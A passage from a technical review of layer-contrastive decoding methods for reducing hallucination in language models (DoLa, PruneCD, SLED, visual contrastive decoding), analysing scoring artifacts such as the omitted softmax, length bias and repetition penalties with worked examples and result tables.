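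The two-stage search may also have put DoLa at a disadvantage. The first stage used a threshold of 0.1, at which the excluded tokens dominate the scores, so the buckets scored almost the same. For Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral and OLMo, the bucket containing all layers beat the upper half by between one and five of the 817 questions. Da Silva and colleagues then switched the constraint off only for the winning bucket, so they never ran these four models with the combination that worked for LLaMA-7B, the upper half of the layers and no constraint. They argue that other buckets are unlikely to help because all the buckets gave similar results, but one would expect similar results if the excluded tokens were hiding the differences. Running each of the four models once with that combination would settle whether it helps them.

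### The missing softmax

Chuang and colleagues left out DoLa's final softmax only for TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, because the results were better without it. They disclose this in an appendix, with both sets of scores for LLaMA-7B. Its MC2 score was 63.8 without the softmax and 52.2 with it. They don't give this comparison for the three larger models, so it is unclear how much of those models' gains would remain with the softmax.

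For a single token the softmax makes no difference to the ranking. It matters when a tester adds up the scores of all the tokens in an answer. If F(x) is the contrast score of token x, its log probability after the softmax is

log p(x) = F(x) − log Z, where Z = Σ P(y) / Q(y)

and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Rearranging, F(x) = log p(x) + log Z. Skipping the softmax therefore adds log Z to the answer's total at every token. With the constraint off, this bonus is never negative: Q(y) is at most 1, so dividing by it cannot make P(y) smaller, and Z is at least as large as the sum of all the P(y), which is 1.

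Suppose that log Z is the same at every position. An answer of n tokens then collects n times that amount, and an eight-token answer collects twice the bonus of a four-token one. In the earlier example about the capital of Washington State, the ratios added up to 11.025, which gives a bonus of 2.4 per token. Here is what that does to two invented answers:

| Answer | Tokens | Total with softmax | Bonus | Total without softmax |
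|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 4 | −6 | 9.6 | 3.6 |
| True | 8 | −11 | 19.2 | 8.2 |

With the softmax, the false answer scores higher, and MC2 for this question is 0.7%. Removing the softmax puts the true answer ahead and raises MC2 to 99%, even though the model's predictions are the same. The true answer starts 5 units behind and has four extra tokens, so any bonus above 1.25 per token would have reversed the order.

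The real bonus may be much larger. If the early layer gives all of LLaMA's 32,000 tokens the same probability, every ratio is 32,000 × P(y), and log Z is about 10.4. The eight-token answer then gains 41.5 units more than the four-token one, so it scores higher even if it is 10¹⁸ times less probable under the model.

Da Silva and colleagues attribute the bias to all the contrast scores being positive. The scores cannot be positive for every token in the vocabulary, because P and Q each sum to one, so P cannot exceed Q everywhere. For the bias to occur, only the tokens in the answers need to have positive scores on average.

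A length bias could also explain an odd result in the original experiments, where subtracting the embedding layer raised MC2 about as much as subtracting a layer just below the top. Subtracting either layer could favor longer answers. If the embedding layer's prediction is nearly flat, subtracting it adds a large bonus for each token. If the subtracted prediction is nearly the same as the final one, each ratio is close to 1 and each contrast score is close to 0. Extra tokens then barely affect an answer's total score, whereas in ordinary scoring each one lowers it.

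To test whether length alone could produce such gains, Da Silva and colleagues dropped the early layer altogether. They took the ordinary final logits, shifted them so that the smallest was zero, added 20 to each, and summed them over the answer without a softmax. These are the MC2 scores for six of the smaller models:

| Model | Ordinary | DoLa with softmax | DoLa without softmax | Final logits plus 20 |
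|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 40.6 | 52.0 | 61.8 | 61.5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 37.2 | 52.5 | 59.7 | 58.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 43.4 | 43.9 | 62.4 | 61.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.8 | 48.8 | 63.4 | 64.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 48.2 | 62.8 | 64.3 |
| OLMo 7B | 39.6 | 39.5 | 61.2 | 51.9 |

With the original scoring, which had no softmax, DoLa would have appeared to add 14 to 22 points to the four models that it did not help with the softmax. Adding a constant did about as well in every model except OLMo, and on MC1 it beat DoLa without the softmax in all ten models. Subtracting a constant lowered the scores, which implies that true answers in TruthfulQA tend to be longer than false ones.

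The researchers chose 20 because it gave the largest improvement, so the last column shows the most a length bonus can add. This does not prove that length accounts for the whole difference, and OLMo's result suggests that something else contributes there. But a method that uses no early layer can match most of these gains, so MC2 scores without the softmax are not evidence that layer contrasts bring out facts.

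For LLaMA-7B, about half of the MC2 gain and most of the MC1 gain remain after the correction. The FACTOR results are more reliable, because Chuang and colleagues kept the softmax there and Da Silva and colleagues obtained nearly the same score (62.5% against 62.0%). Length can have little effect on FACTOR, because the false sentences are small edits of the true one and the standard score is an average per token, which cancels any constant bonus.

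### Correct and incorrect answers rising together

Da Silva and colleagues attribute DoLa's poor results to its assumption that factual knowledge builds up gradually across layers. They used the logit lens to plot the probabilities of correct and incorrect answer tokens at each layer on TruthfulQA. Both stayed low through most of the network and then rose sharply at the same layer. They argue that when an early layer gives both answers almost no probability, subtracting its prediction provides little information about which one is right.

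They cite Wiegreffe and colleagues' patching study of multiple-choice questions, which traced the choice of a letter to a few specific layers. Another finding from that study parallels the joint rise more directly. Wiegreffe and colleagues decoded the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks in OLMo 7B Instruct separately, and found that the feed-forward blocks raised the logits of all the answer letters by similar amounts. The gap between the chosen letter and the others came from attention, mainly in layers 26, 27 and 29 of 32, and only one to four of the 32 heads in a layer had a noticeable effect on any letter. A token's rise between two layers can therefore come mostly from an increase shared by all candidate answers, with only a small part favouring the correct one.

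However, Wiegreffe and colleagues' prompts show the model all the options and have it answer with a single letter, so the whole decision is made at one token position. To score a TruthfulQA answer, DoLa's tests instead add up scores over all its tokens, most of which have no bearing on whether it is true. "You get seven years of bad luck" and "You might cut yourself" both start with "You", and the tokens that make the first false and the second true come later, after different text, so there is no single layer at which the model picks between the two answers.

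The plots also have trouble showing what DoLa uses, because the method depends on the ratio of two early probabilities and not on their size. Take these invented figures:

| Token | Early layer | Final layer | Final ÷ early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.0001 | 0.30 | 3,000 |
| Incorrect | 0.0002 | 0.40 | 2,000 |

On a plot that runs from 0 to 1, the probabilities of both tokens appear to stay at zero and then rise together, yet DoLa switches the answer from the incorrect token to the correct one. If the two early probabilities were swapped, the plot would look the same, but DoLa would increase the incorrect token's lead. A joint rise therefore does not show that the subtraction is uninformative, but the outcome depends on differences between very small probabilities, which could easily be noise.

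The diagnosis also does not explain why DoLa improved some models and not others. Da Silva and colleagues describe the same joint rise in LLaMA-7B, Pythia, Llama 3 8B and Mistral, but only the first two improved with DoLa. Part of the sudden rise may also come from the logit lens, which often decodes early states badly and can show the answer later than the layer that determines it.

Da Silva and colleagues looked for other causes but found no clear one. They suspected that a late rise comes from a second stage of training on better-quality text, which many newer models go through. But in OLMo the late rise was already present after 100 billion training tokens, under 4% of the total, and the second stage made no visible difference. They also saw no link between a late rise and a model's number of layers or heads, vocabulary size or activation function.

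They then measured how little each block changes the residual stream. For a residual stream r and a block output h, they define *apathy* as

apathy = (1 + cosine of the angle between r and h) × (length of r − length of h)

If r has length 10 and h has length 2 at a right angle to it, apathy is 8. It is 0 if the two have equal length. Apathy began to rise at about the layer where the answer tokens did, which varied between models. But the measure is not very informative, because it depends on the absolute length of r. The residual stream tends to grow longer with depth, so apathy would often rise even if each block's relative contribution stayed the same.

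### The case for DoLa after the correction

Chuang and colleagues anticipated part of the criticism. In the appendix where they disclose the missing softmax, they point out that DoLa beats ordinary decoding by a wide margin with or without it. The replication supports this for LLaMA-7B, but only with the constraint off.

The stronger evidence for DoLa comes from written answers, where it raised the share that were both true and informative by 12 to 17 points. The scoring problem does not affect this result, because greedy decoding takes the token with the highest score, which is the same token before and after the softmax, and does not add up scores over answers of different lengths. DoLa also improved the written answers of MPT-7B, which is outside the LLaMA family. Da Silva and colleagues did not test written answers, so their null results for Llama 3, Mistral and the others apply only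 to the scoring of fixed answers.

Results from other studies are mixed. Da Silva and colleagues cite papers by Tian and colleagues (2023) and Pan and colleagues (2024) in which DoLa brought little or no improvement to fine-tuned models. However, a 2026 study, discussed with the later methods, reports gains on Mistral-7B, one of the models whose scores did not change in this test.

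## Whether the subtracted prediction carries information

DoLa can correct an answer only if the early layer ranks the candidate words differently from the final layer. If the early prediction gives every word the same probability, subtracting it changes nothing. *PruneCD* reports that DoLa's early predictions are nearly this uniform in a newer Llama model. It proposes instead subtracting the prediction from a pass that skips some layers and runs the rest.

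### Nearly uniform early predictions

The researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. They measured the entropy of each prediction, using natural logarithms, and counted how many of its 25 most probable tokens were also in the final layer's top 25. They did the same for a version of the model that skips eight middle layers:

| Prediction | Average entropy | As spread out as an even choice among | Top-25 tokens shared with the final layer |
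|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 1.37 | 4 tokens | 25 |
| Eight layers skipped | 2.27 | 10 tokens | 15.50 |
| DoLa's early layer | 11.75 | 127,000 tokens | 0.43 |

Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so the entropy of a uniform prediction would be ln 128,256, or about 11.76. For a question about who followed Arthur Balfour as British Prime Minister, none of the early layer's top 25 tokens appeared in the final layer's top 25, and all their logits were below 0.3.

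Suppose the early prediction is exactly uniform, so that Q(x) = 1/V for a vocabulary of V tokens. The contrast score of each plausible token is then

F(x) = log P(x) − log (1/V) = log P(x) + log V

The softmax cancels log V, because it is the same for every token, and leaves

new probability of x = P(x) / (total final-layer probability of the plausible tokens)

This is the ordinary prediction with the implausible tokens removed. Greedy decoding picks the same token as before, and sampling changes only in that it can no longer pick the least likely tokens.

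The measured predictions are not exactly uniform, as their entropy is about 0.012 below the maximum. For a nearly flat distribution, this difference is about half the variance of the logits, which gives a standard deviation of roughly 0.15. The early probabilities of two random tokens would then typically differ by a factor of about 1.2. DoLa could therefore reverse the ranking of two tokens with close final-layer probabilities, such as 0.42 and 0.38, but would rarely do so for 0.60 and 0.20. The overlap of 0.43 tokens is also well above the 0.005 expected by chance, so the early layer does contain a little information about the next token.

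Some of the flatness probably arises because the researchers used Hugging Face's implementation, which decodes early states without the final normalisation. Normalisation rescales the state and therefore the logits. If it made the logits ten times larger, the typical ratio between two tokens' probabilities would grow from 1.2 to about 9. But predictions from a correctly decoded middle layer can also be quite flat. Wendler and colleagues did normalise, and they found an entropy of about 14 bits out of a possible 15 in the first half of Llama 2's 80 layers. The formulas in Chuang and colleagues' paper don't include the normalisation for either layer, so it is unclear from them how flat the early predictions were in the original experiments.

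Uniform early predictions would explain why DoLa hardly changed the TruthfulQA scores of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and three other models when Da Silva and colleagues tested it. They got those scores with the softmax on and the plausibility constraint off, and under these settings subtracting a uniform prediction gives exactly the ordinary score. Without the softmax, the subtraction would add the length bonus they identified. Measuring the entropy of the five models' early predictions would test this explanation.

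However, the early predictions cannot all be uniform. In Chuang and colleagues' experiments, choosing the early layer at random gave lower FACTOR scores than DoLa. If every early layer had given a uniform prediction, the choice of layer would not have affected the scores.

### What changed DoLa's answers

On TruthfulQA, switching Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from greedy decoding to DoLa lowered the share of truthful answers from 88.86% to 79.11%, so the share containing a falsehood nearly doubled. The share of informative answers rose from 42.03% to 66.46%. A subtraction that can only reverse near-ties is unlikely to have caused such large changes.

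The repetition penalty could have made the model less likely to reply "I have no comment". The prompt told the model to give that reply unless it was completely certain, so every word of the reply counted as a repetition. *PruneCD* used a penalty of 1.2 with DoLa, and it is unclear whether the greedy baseline had one too.

The penalty's strength depends on the level of the scores, which the softmax ignores. With a uniform early prediction, the score of a plausible token is log P(x) + 11.76. This is a large positive number, and the penalty divides it by 1.2. Suppose the final layer gives 0.60 to "I", which would begin a refusal, and 0.10 to "There", which has not appeared in the prompt. The probabilities are invented:

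| Token | Final probability | Score after subtraction | Score after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (in the prompt) | 0.60 | 11.25 | 9.38 |
| There (new) | 0.10 | 9.46 | 9.46 |

"There" wins although the model considers it only a sixth as likely. In general, a new token y overtakes a repeated token x when

P(y) > P(x)^(5/6) / V^(1/6)

and V^(1/6) is about 7.1 for Llama 3.1. The uniform subtraction would do nothing on its own, but it raises all the scores to a level at which the penalty is severe.

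This would produce fewer refusals, and so more informative answers and fewer truthful ones, which matches the results. Some other results also fit. TriviaQA answers are only a few words long, which leaves little room for repetition, and DoLa raised accuracy there only from 67.00% to 67.29%. On StrategyQA, DoLa lowered accuracy from 75.41% to 73.41%, and Chuang and colleagues found that the penalty also hurt ordinary decoding on that test. However, the penalty hurt ordinary decoding on GSM8K too, and DoLa raised accuracy there by a point.

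The shift towards informative answers is not specific to subtracting an early layer. Activation Decoding, a 2024 method that adjusts token probabilities using the model's internal activations, had nearly the same effect on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct:

| Method | True | Informative |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 84.81 | 44.68 |
| DoLa | 72.03 | 74.18 |
| Activation Decoding | 74.18 | 74.05 |
| END | 87.34 | 40.13 |

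But END, a 2025 method that uses the entropy of a token's probability across layers, did not cause this shift. A shared penalty is therefore a convincing explanation only if END ran without the penalty or produced scores in a range where the penalty had little effect.

The choice of candidate bucket is a less likely cause. The researchers tried the lower and upper halves of the layers for each test and reported the better result, which gives DoLa a small advantage. But on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, DoLa always picked the shallowest layer available, layer 0 or layer 16. Layer 0 contains no information about the question, and the early predictions from the upper half were nearly uniform, so choosing between them could hardly raise informativeness by 24 points.

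The penalty is the most likely explanation, but this has not been tested. One could test it directly by adding 11.76 to the final log probabilities, applying the penalty, and decoding greedily without an early layer.

The same test would be useful for the original experiments. DoLa sharply reduced LLaMA-33B's refusals on TruthfulQA, where the prompt also mentioned "I have no comment". Chuang and colleagues varied the repetition penalty on StrategyQA and GSM8K, but not on TruthfulQA's written answers. Most of the 33B model's gain could come from answering more questions, so if their baseline had no penalty, the penalty may account for much of that gain. LLaMA-7B rarely refused even without DoLa, so its gain must come mostly from changes in what it answered.

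### An amateur that skips layers

According to *PruneCD*, early exit makes a poor amateur because it skips the upper layers, which amplify probabilities that earlier layers have shaped. The PruneCD method instead skips a few chosen layers and runs all the others, including the last. Residual connections make this possible, and Lad and colleagues found that models keep most of their accuracy when they lose a single layer.

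If A(x) is the probability of token x with those layers skipped, the score is

score(x) = log P(x) − λ log A(x)

The number λ sets the strength of the contrast, and λ = 1 gives DoLa's formula with a different amateur. The plausibility constraint and the repetition penalty stay the same.

The method chooses the layers to skip once, before it generates any text:

1. Find the half of the layers that the model can lose with the smallest rise in perplexity on web text.
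2. Remove each of these layers on its own and measure the model's MC1 score on TruthfulQA.
3. Skip the layers whose removal lowers MC1 the most. The 8-billion-parameter model skips between three and eight.

The first step assumes that factual errors rarely make a sentence less fluent. A sentence with "1916" instead of "1911" is still good English, so the search targets layers that matter more for facts than for fluency. This step mainly saves time, and results without it were similar. Testing layers one at a time also saves a lot of work, since there are 35,960 ways to choose four layers out of 32. However, it can miss layers that matter only in combination, such as two that can each substitute for the other.

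Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Contrastive Decoding via Language-Agnostic Layers Skipping*, had already built an amateur by skipping layers, but for a different reason. They found that DoLa worked poorly on non-English tasks because the early and final predictions were in different languages, as with "flower" and "花" in Llama 2. This also implies that some early exits carry information, because a uniform prediction would not favor any language.

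These are the main results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in per cent. Natural Questions is another test of short factual answers:

| Test | Greedy | DoLa | PruneCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, written answers: true | 88.86 | 79.11 | 92.78 |
| TruthfulQA, written answers: informative | 42.03 | 66.46 | 85.19 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice (MC1) | 38.61 | 38.73 | 42.78 |
| TriviaQA | 67.00 | 67.29 | 67.49 |
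| Natural Questions | 36.98 | 37.34 | 37.62 |
| StrategyQA | 75.41 | 73.41 | 76.55 |
| GSM8K | 77.18 | 78.17 | 81.43 |

Much of the largest gain, on written TruthfulQA answers, comes from how the test scores refusals. With PruneCD, the model often added a reason to "I have no comment", so the answer counted as informative as well as true. For example, when asked which subject all Asians are best at, it declined to comment and explained that no credible evidence supports such a claim. This answer is better than a bare refusal, but it does not require the model to recall a fact it would otherwise have missed.

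The paper's combined score for this test rises from 37.34 to 79.04. This score is the percentage of true answers multiplied by the percentage of informative answers, not the share of answers that were both. That share also rose, from at most 42% with greedy decoding to at least 78% with PruneCD, whose two percentages add up to 178. The search also used TruthfulQA to choose the layers, so the other tests are better evidence that the method works in general.

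On short factual questions the gains were very small, about 55 of 11,313 questions on TriviaQA and about 23 of 3,610 on Natural Questions. One reason is that the contrast was weak on these tests, with λ between 0.1 and 0.3. At λ = 0.2, a tenfold difference between two tokens in the amateur prediction changes their final ratio by a factor of only 1.6.

The choice of layers mattered little here. With the same λ and number of skipped layers, Zhu and colleagues' method scored 67.0% on TriviaQA and PruneCD scored 67.1%. The difference was larger on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, where the scores were 52.2% and 53.3%.

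The maths results are more impressive. PruneCD gained 3 to 5 points on GSM8K with all three Llama models, and nearly as much when the researchers fixed λ at 0.2 for every task. But the repetition penalty makes these gains hard to interpret too. If the penalty acts on the score in the formula above, it has little effect on PruneCD, because the scores are close to zero. With λ = 0.2, a repeated token with a final probability of 0.60 and an amateur probability of 0.40 has a score of −0.33, which the penalty lowers only to −0.39, whereas DoLa's score fell by nearly 2 units in the earlier example. A worked solution has to reuse the numbers in the question, so if the greedy baseline also had a penalty, PruneCD may have gained partly by avoiding that penalty.

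On Mistral-7B-Instruct, PruneCD again improved the written TruthfulQA answers and raised GSM8K by 2.6 points, but MC2 fell from 65.13 to 60.38. In a chat test judged by GPT-4o, PruneCD's answers won 111 of 160 comparisons with greedy decoding and lost 28. PruneCD was nearly as fast as greedy decoding, at 33.7 tokens per second compared with 35.8, because it runs the full and shortened versions of the model together as a batch of two. DoLa generated 30.8 tokens per second.

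### Contrasts replaced by constants and noise

None of these experiments keeps the rest of the procedure and removes only the contrast. Researchers have done this for models that take images as well as text, which often describe objects that are not in the picture. The methods they tested build their amateurs in three ways:

- **Visual contrastive decoding** corrupts the picture with random noise.
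- **Instruction contrastive decoding** leaves the picture alone and puts a misleading role description before the question.
- **Self-introspective decoding** drops most image tokens after the early layers, sparing a few that had attracted little attention there.

All three methods take the amateur prediction from the last layer rather than an early exit, after altering the input or dropping image tokens. With the usual settings, they add the difference between the normal and amateur logits to the normal logits, which gives each token a weight of P²/A. They also use the plausibility constraint.

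Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, showed how the constraint can raise accuracy on its own when a model samples its answers. They asked LLaVA-v1.5-7B whether a picture contained a mobile phone. The model gave the correct answer, "No", a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%, so ordinary sampling would be wrong 8.8% of the time. The constraint removes any token with less than a tenth of the top probability, here 9.12%. This eliminates "Yes", so the model always answers this question correctly.

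They then sampled answers with the constraint but no contrast. These are LLaVA-v1.5-7B's accuracies on yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, from the POPE benchmark. Half the questions name an absent object, which the benchmark picks at random, from common objects, or from objects that often appear alongside those in the picture:

| Method | Random | Common | Often seen together |
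|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 83.8 | 77.3 | 75.1 |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 85.4 | 78.6 | 76.3 |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 86.6 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Instruction contrastive decoding | 85.2 | 78.1 | 75.8 |
| Self-introspective decoding | 84.9 | 78.4 | 76.3 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the constraint accounts for nearly all of the gains. This is true of instruction contrastive decoding, which scored below the constraint alone in all nine comparisons across three models, so the contrast lowered its scores. The claim is a little too strong for visual contrastive decoding, which scored 0.1 to 1.2 points above the constraint alone in all nine comparisons. The constraint supplied about 70% of visual contrastive decoding's average gain.

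The rest of the gain may come from sharper sampling rather than better object recognition. The weight P²/A can make the more likely answer even more probable when the amateur's prediction carries no information. With a uniform amateur, probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 become 0.84 and 0.16, so the model samples its less likely answer about half as often.

A bias towards "Yes" also helps on some sets of pictures. With greedy decoding, LLaVA answered "Yes" to 39.2% of questions on one set, where half the correct answers were "Yes". Visual contrastive decoding raised the share of "Yes" answers to 46.4% and accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another set, where the model already answered "Yes" too often, the same method lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%. A crude rule changed the answer to "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" were close. It raised accuracy on the first set to 89.6%,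 more than visual contrastive decoding did.

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, extended these controls to captions. They had three models describe 500 photographs and measured the percentage of captions that mentioned an absent object, so lower is better:

| Method | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
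|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Self-introspective decoding | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding did best on every model, and the constraint alone beat the contrastive methods in five of six comparisons. The exception was self-introspective decoding on LLaVA, which beat the constraint by 1.6 points, or about eight captions.

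They also replaced the contrast with random noise with the same mean and spread, and kept the constraint. On LLaVA, 51.4% of captions then mentioned an absent object, compared with 57.2% for visual contrastive decoding. With noise matched to self-introspective decoding, the figure was 51.5%, compared with 51.8% for the method itself. These figures are averages of three runs on only one model. It is unclear whether each token received its own random number. If all tokens received the same one, the softmax would cancel it and the test would only repeat the constraint-only control. Either way, the noise contains no information about the image.

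On the yes-or-no questions, a constant can replace the contrast with little or no loss of accuracy. Bendre and colleagues calculated how far each method moved LLaVA towards "Yes" or "No" on average, and applied that same shift to all 9,000 questions. Accuracy rose from 85.04% to 86.48% for visual contrastive decoding and from 85.89% to 86.43% for self-introspective decoding, and fell from 85.04% to 84.93% for instruction contrastive decoding. The question-by-question differences between the two predictions therefore lowered accuracy for two methods and raised it by only 0.11 percentage points for the third.

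Bendre and colleagues also claim that the contrast is unrelated to whether the model is hallucinating. Their results support this for visual contrastive decoding, whose effect distinguished false "Yes" answers from correct ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.52). Self-introspective decoding reached 0.69, so its contrast contains some relevant information. But it pushed the model towards "Yes" whether or not the object was present, though less strongly when it was absent, so it tended to reinforce the false answers.

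In these methods, linear probes on the amateur's hidden states could still detect whether the object was present, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.94. Much of the correct information is therefore in both predictions and cancels in the subtraction. DoLa has the opposite problem in Llama 3.1, where the early layer's prediction contained almost nothing to subtract.

### How far these criticisms apply to DoLa

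The constraint by itself cannot change which token greedy decoding picks, because the most probable token always passes. Chuang and colleagues used greedy decoding for TruthfulQA's written answers, StrategyQA and GSM8K, so the constraint does not explain those gains. In principle, it could matter when combined with the repetition penalty, which Hugging Face's code applies afterwards. If the penalty demotes the top token, the constraint limits which tokens can replace it. But with a uniform early prediction, a replacement needs at least 14% of the top token's probability, so it would pass the constraint's 10% threshold anyway.

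The criticism therefore applies to DoLa's generated text only when the tokens are sampled. In the original experiments, only the chat test used sampling. Its temperature of 0.7 favours probable tokens, but a long answer can still include improbable ones. If the tokens below the threshold have a combined probability of only 1% at each step, a 200-token answer has an 87% chance of containing at least one. Removing them could improve the writing without making it more factual, and GPT-4 did rate the grammar and cohesion of DoLa's answers higher for three of the four models. Sampling with the constraint alone would have been a fairer baseline.

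The constraint can also dominate the scoring of fixed answers, as it did in LLaMA-7B's multiple-choice results. Scoring the FACTOR sentences with the constraint but without subtracting an early layer's prediction would show how much the subtraction adds.

The noise control would be informative even with greedy decoding, because random changes to the scores can change which token ranks first. The closest existing test for DoLa is Chuang and colleagues' random choice of layer, but a random layer still gives a real prediction, which may contain information. Replacing the early layer's scores with noise of the same spread, while keeping the constraint and the penalty, would separate the effect of that information from the effect of disturbing the final ranking.

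## Later methods that choose layers differently or use all of them

DoLa picks one early layer by JSD and treats the final layer's prediction as the best the model can produce. Later methods try to improve on both decisions. Some use a different signal to choose the layer, some use every layer, and some extend the predictions past the last layer. Nearly all of them still favour tokens that gain probability in the later layers, so they share DoLa's main assumption.

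### Choosing the layer by attention

*Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) changes only how DoLa picks the early layer. At each position, it averages the attention weights of all heads in a layer to get one distribution over the earlier tokens. One rule picks the layer whose attention differs most from the last layer's, again measured by JSD. The other two pick the layer with the most spread-out attention (highest entropy) or the most concentrated (lowest entropy). The hypothesis is that a layer's attention pattern shows when factual knowledge enters the prediction.

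They also found that on TruthfulQA with LLaMA-7B, where the candidates started at layer 16, DoLa chose layer 16 in over 80% of cases, so always subtracting layer 16 would be nearly the same method. This helps explain why a fixed layer did about as well as DoLa on short answers in Chuang and colleagues' experiments. The finding also agrees with *PruneCD*, in which DoLa always chose the shallowest layer available on Llama 3.1.

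These are the MC2 scores on TruthfulQA, in per cent:

| Model | Ordinary | DoLa | Attention JSD | Most spread-out attention | Most concentrated attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 40.4 | 56.5 | 56.2 | 55.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA-13B | 42.7 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 60.4 | 60.7 |
| LLaMA-33B | 47.1 | 57.7 | 57.5 | 57.8 | 57.6 |
| LLaMA-65B | 46.5 | 58.7 | 59.0 | 59.7 | 59.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 47.5 | 57.7 | 57.7 | 57.6 | 58.2 |
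| Mistral-7B | 48.0 | 56.3 | 56.4 | 56.3 | 56.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1 | 57.4 | 57.5 | 57.4 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.5 | 55.9 | 55.9 | 55.9 | 56.0 |
| Phi-2 | 42.8 | 55.5 | 55.1 | 53.3 | 59.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 42.6 | 3.0 | 46.9 | 54.3 | 53.3 |

The comparison with DoLa is fair in one important way, because every rule got its own candidate bucket through the same validation procedure. But the attention rules' advantage is small. Leaving aside Gemma-2-2B, the best of them beat DoLa by more than a point in only three models, and DoLa had the highest or joint highest MC1 score in seven of the ten. DoLa's MC2 score of 3.0 for Gemma-2-2B must be a numerical error. Its MC1 score for that model was 34.3, which means a true answer ranked first on 34.3% of questions. Whenever a true answer outranks four false ones, true answers hold at least a fifth of the total probability, so MC2 should be at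 least about 7.

The clearest gain is on LLaMA-7B, where the rule for concentrated attention mostly chose layers 22 to 30. Sakai and colleagues suggest that the rule adapts to the context. However, Chuang and colleagues got an MC2 score of 68.3 on the same model by always subtracting layer 30, so moving to deeper layers may be enough to produce the gain. A fixed deep layer would have been a useful baseline.

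Sakai and colleagues also ran this rule with only one attention head per layer. Using head 6 raised LLaMA-7B's MC3 score to 38.4, compared with 30.5 for DoLa, and head 6 came first in three of five random samples of 100 questions. They conclude that specific heads carry a signal about factuality. This is hard to accept as it stands, because heads are numbered arbitrarily within each layer. Head 6 of layer 20 has no more in common with head 6 of layer 24 than with any other head in that layer, so the rule compares unrelated heads, one from each layer.

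On FACTOR, the attention rules and DoLa mostly scored within a point of each other. DoLa had opposite effects on the two smallest models outside the Llama family. It raised Phi-2's score by about 4 points on both the Wikipedia and news sets, but lowered Gemma-2-2B's by 12 points on Wikipedia and 21 on news. Phi-2 has 2.7 billion parameters and Gemma-2-2B is similar in size, so size alone doesn't determine whether DoLa helps a small model.

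### The conflicting results on Mistral-7B

In the table above, DoLa raised Mistral-7B's MC2 score from 48.0 to 56.3, but in the ten-model test, da Silva and colleagues found almost no change (48.1 to 48.2). The scores without DoLa are nearly the same, so the two teams must have applied or scored DoLa differently.

The gain hardly depended on which layer Sakai and colleagues subtracted. DoLa, which chose from the lower half of Mistral's layers, scored 56.3, and the attention-JSD rule, which chose from the upper half, scored 56.4. Using only half of the heads changed the result by at most 0.2 points. If the early predictions held different amounts of factual knowledge, the choice of layer should have mattered more.

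If the early prediction is nearly uniform, that would explain why the choice of layer makes little difference. With the softmax and without the plausibility constraint, subtracting a nearly uniform prediction would leave the score at 48.0. Without the softmax, subtracting it would produce the length bonus described earlier. That bonus would be the same for every layer, so it would raise MC2 equally under every rule for choosing layers.

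Two other facts support this. First, Sakai and colleagues follow Chuang and colleagues' evaluation protocol, which omits the softmax on this test but keeps it on FACTOR, and both teams found that DoLa doesn't change Mistral's score of about 76% on FACTOR's news set. Second, MC2 was between 55.9 and 57.4 for Mistral, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, although their ordinary scores differ by up to 4.6 points. A score that depends largely on answer length would be similar across models in this way.

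A missing softmax doesn't explain every number. Da Silva and colleagues measured 62.8 for Mistral without the softmax, well above 56.3. LLaMA-7B's 56.5 also falls between the 52.2 and 63.8 that Chuang and colleagues reported with and without it. Some other difference in the code must contribute. Sakai and colleagues do not state whether they applied the softmax, so its absence is the most likely explanation but unconfirmed. Scoring Mistral again with the softmax would settle the question.

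Mistral also gained 4 points on FACTOR's Wikipedia set, which da Silva and colleagues did not test, and this gain was also almost identical under all four rules. The plausibility constraint might cause the gain, since it treats all layers alike, but a missing softmax would have little effect on FACTOR.

### SLED

*SLED* (Zhang, Juan and colleagues, 2024) uses all the early layers instead of choosing among them. One reason is that DoLa did worse on Llama 2 7B when it had more layers to choose from, a pattern also seen in Chuang and colleagues' experiments. The method, Self Logits Evolution Decoding, uses the early layers to estimate a *latent distribution*, meaning what the model has learned about the next token as opposed to what it outputs. It then moves the final logits a little towards that estimate.

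Let Qₙ be the prediction of early layer n, and let r be the final logits minus the logits at layer n. If training pushed layer n towards predicting token i with certainty, its logits would move in the direction eᵢ − Qₙ, where eᵢ gives token i a probability of 1. SLED measures how well the actual movement r matches that direction, using the cosine of the angle between them:

mᵢ⁽ⁿ⁾ = max(cos(r, eᵢ − Qₙ), 0)²

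It adds these values over all early layers and rescales them to sum to 1, which gives the latent distribution M. With a softmax temperature of 1, the update is

new logit of i = final logit of i − α (P(i) − M(i))

The term in brackets is the gradient of KL(M‖P) with respect to the logit, so this is one step of gradient descent. To save time, SLED updates only the k most probable tokens and sets all other logits to a very low value, such as −1,000.

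Take an invented example with one early layer and α = 1, for the capital of British Columbia:

| Token | Early logit | Final logit | Final probability | Latent distribution | New logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vancouver | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.51 | 0 | 1.49 | 0.27 |
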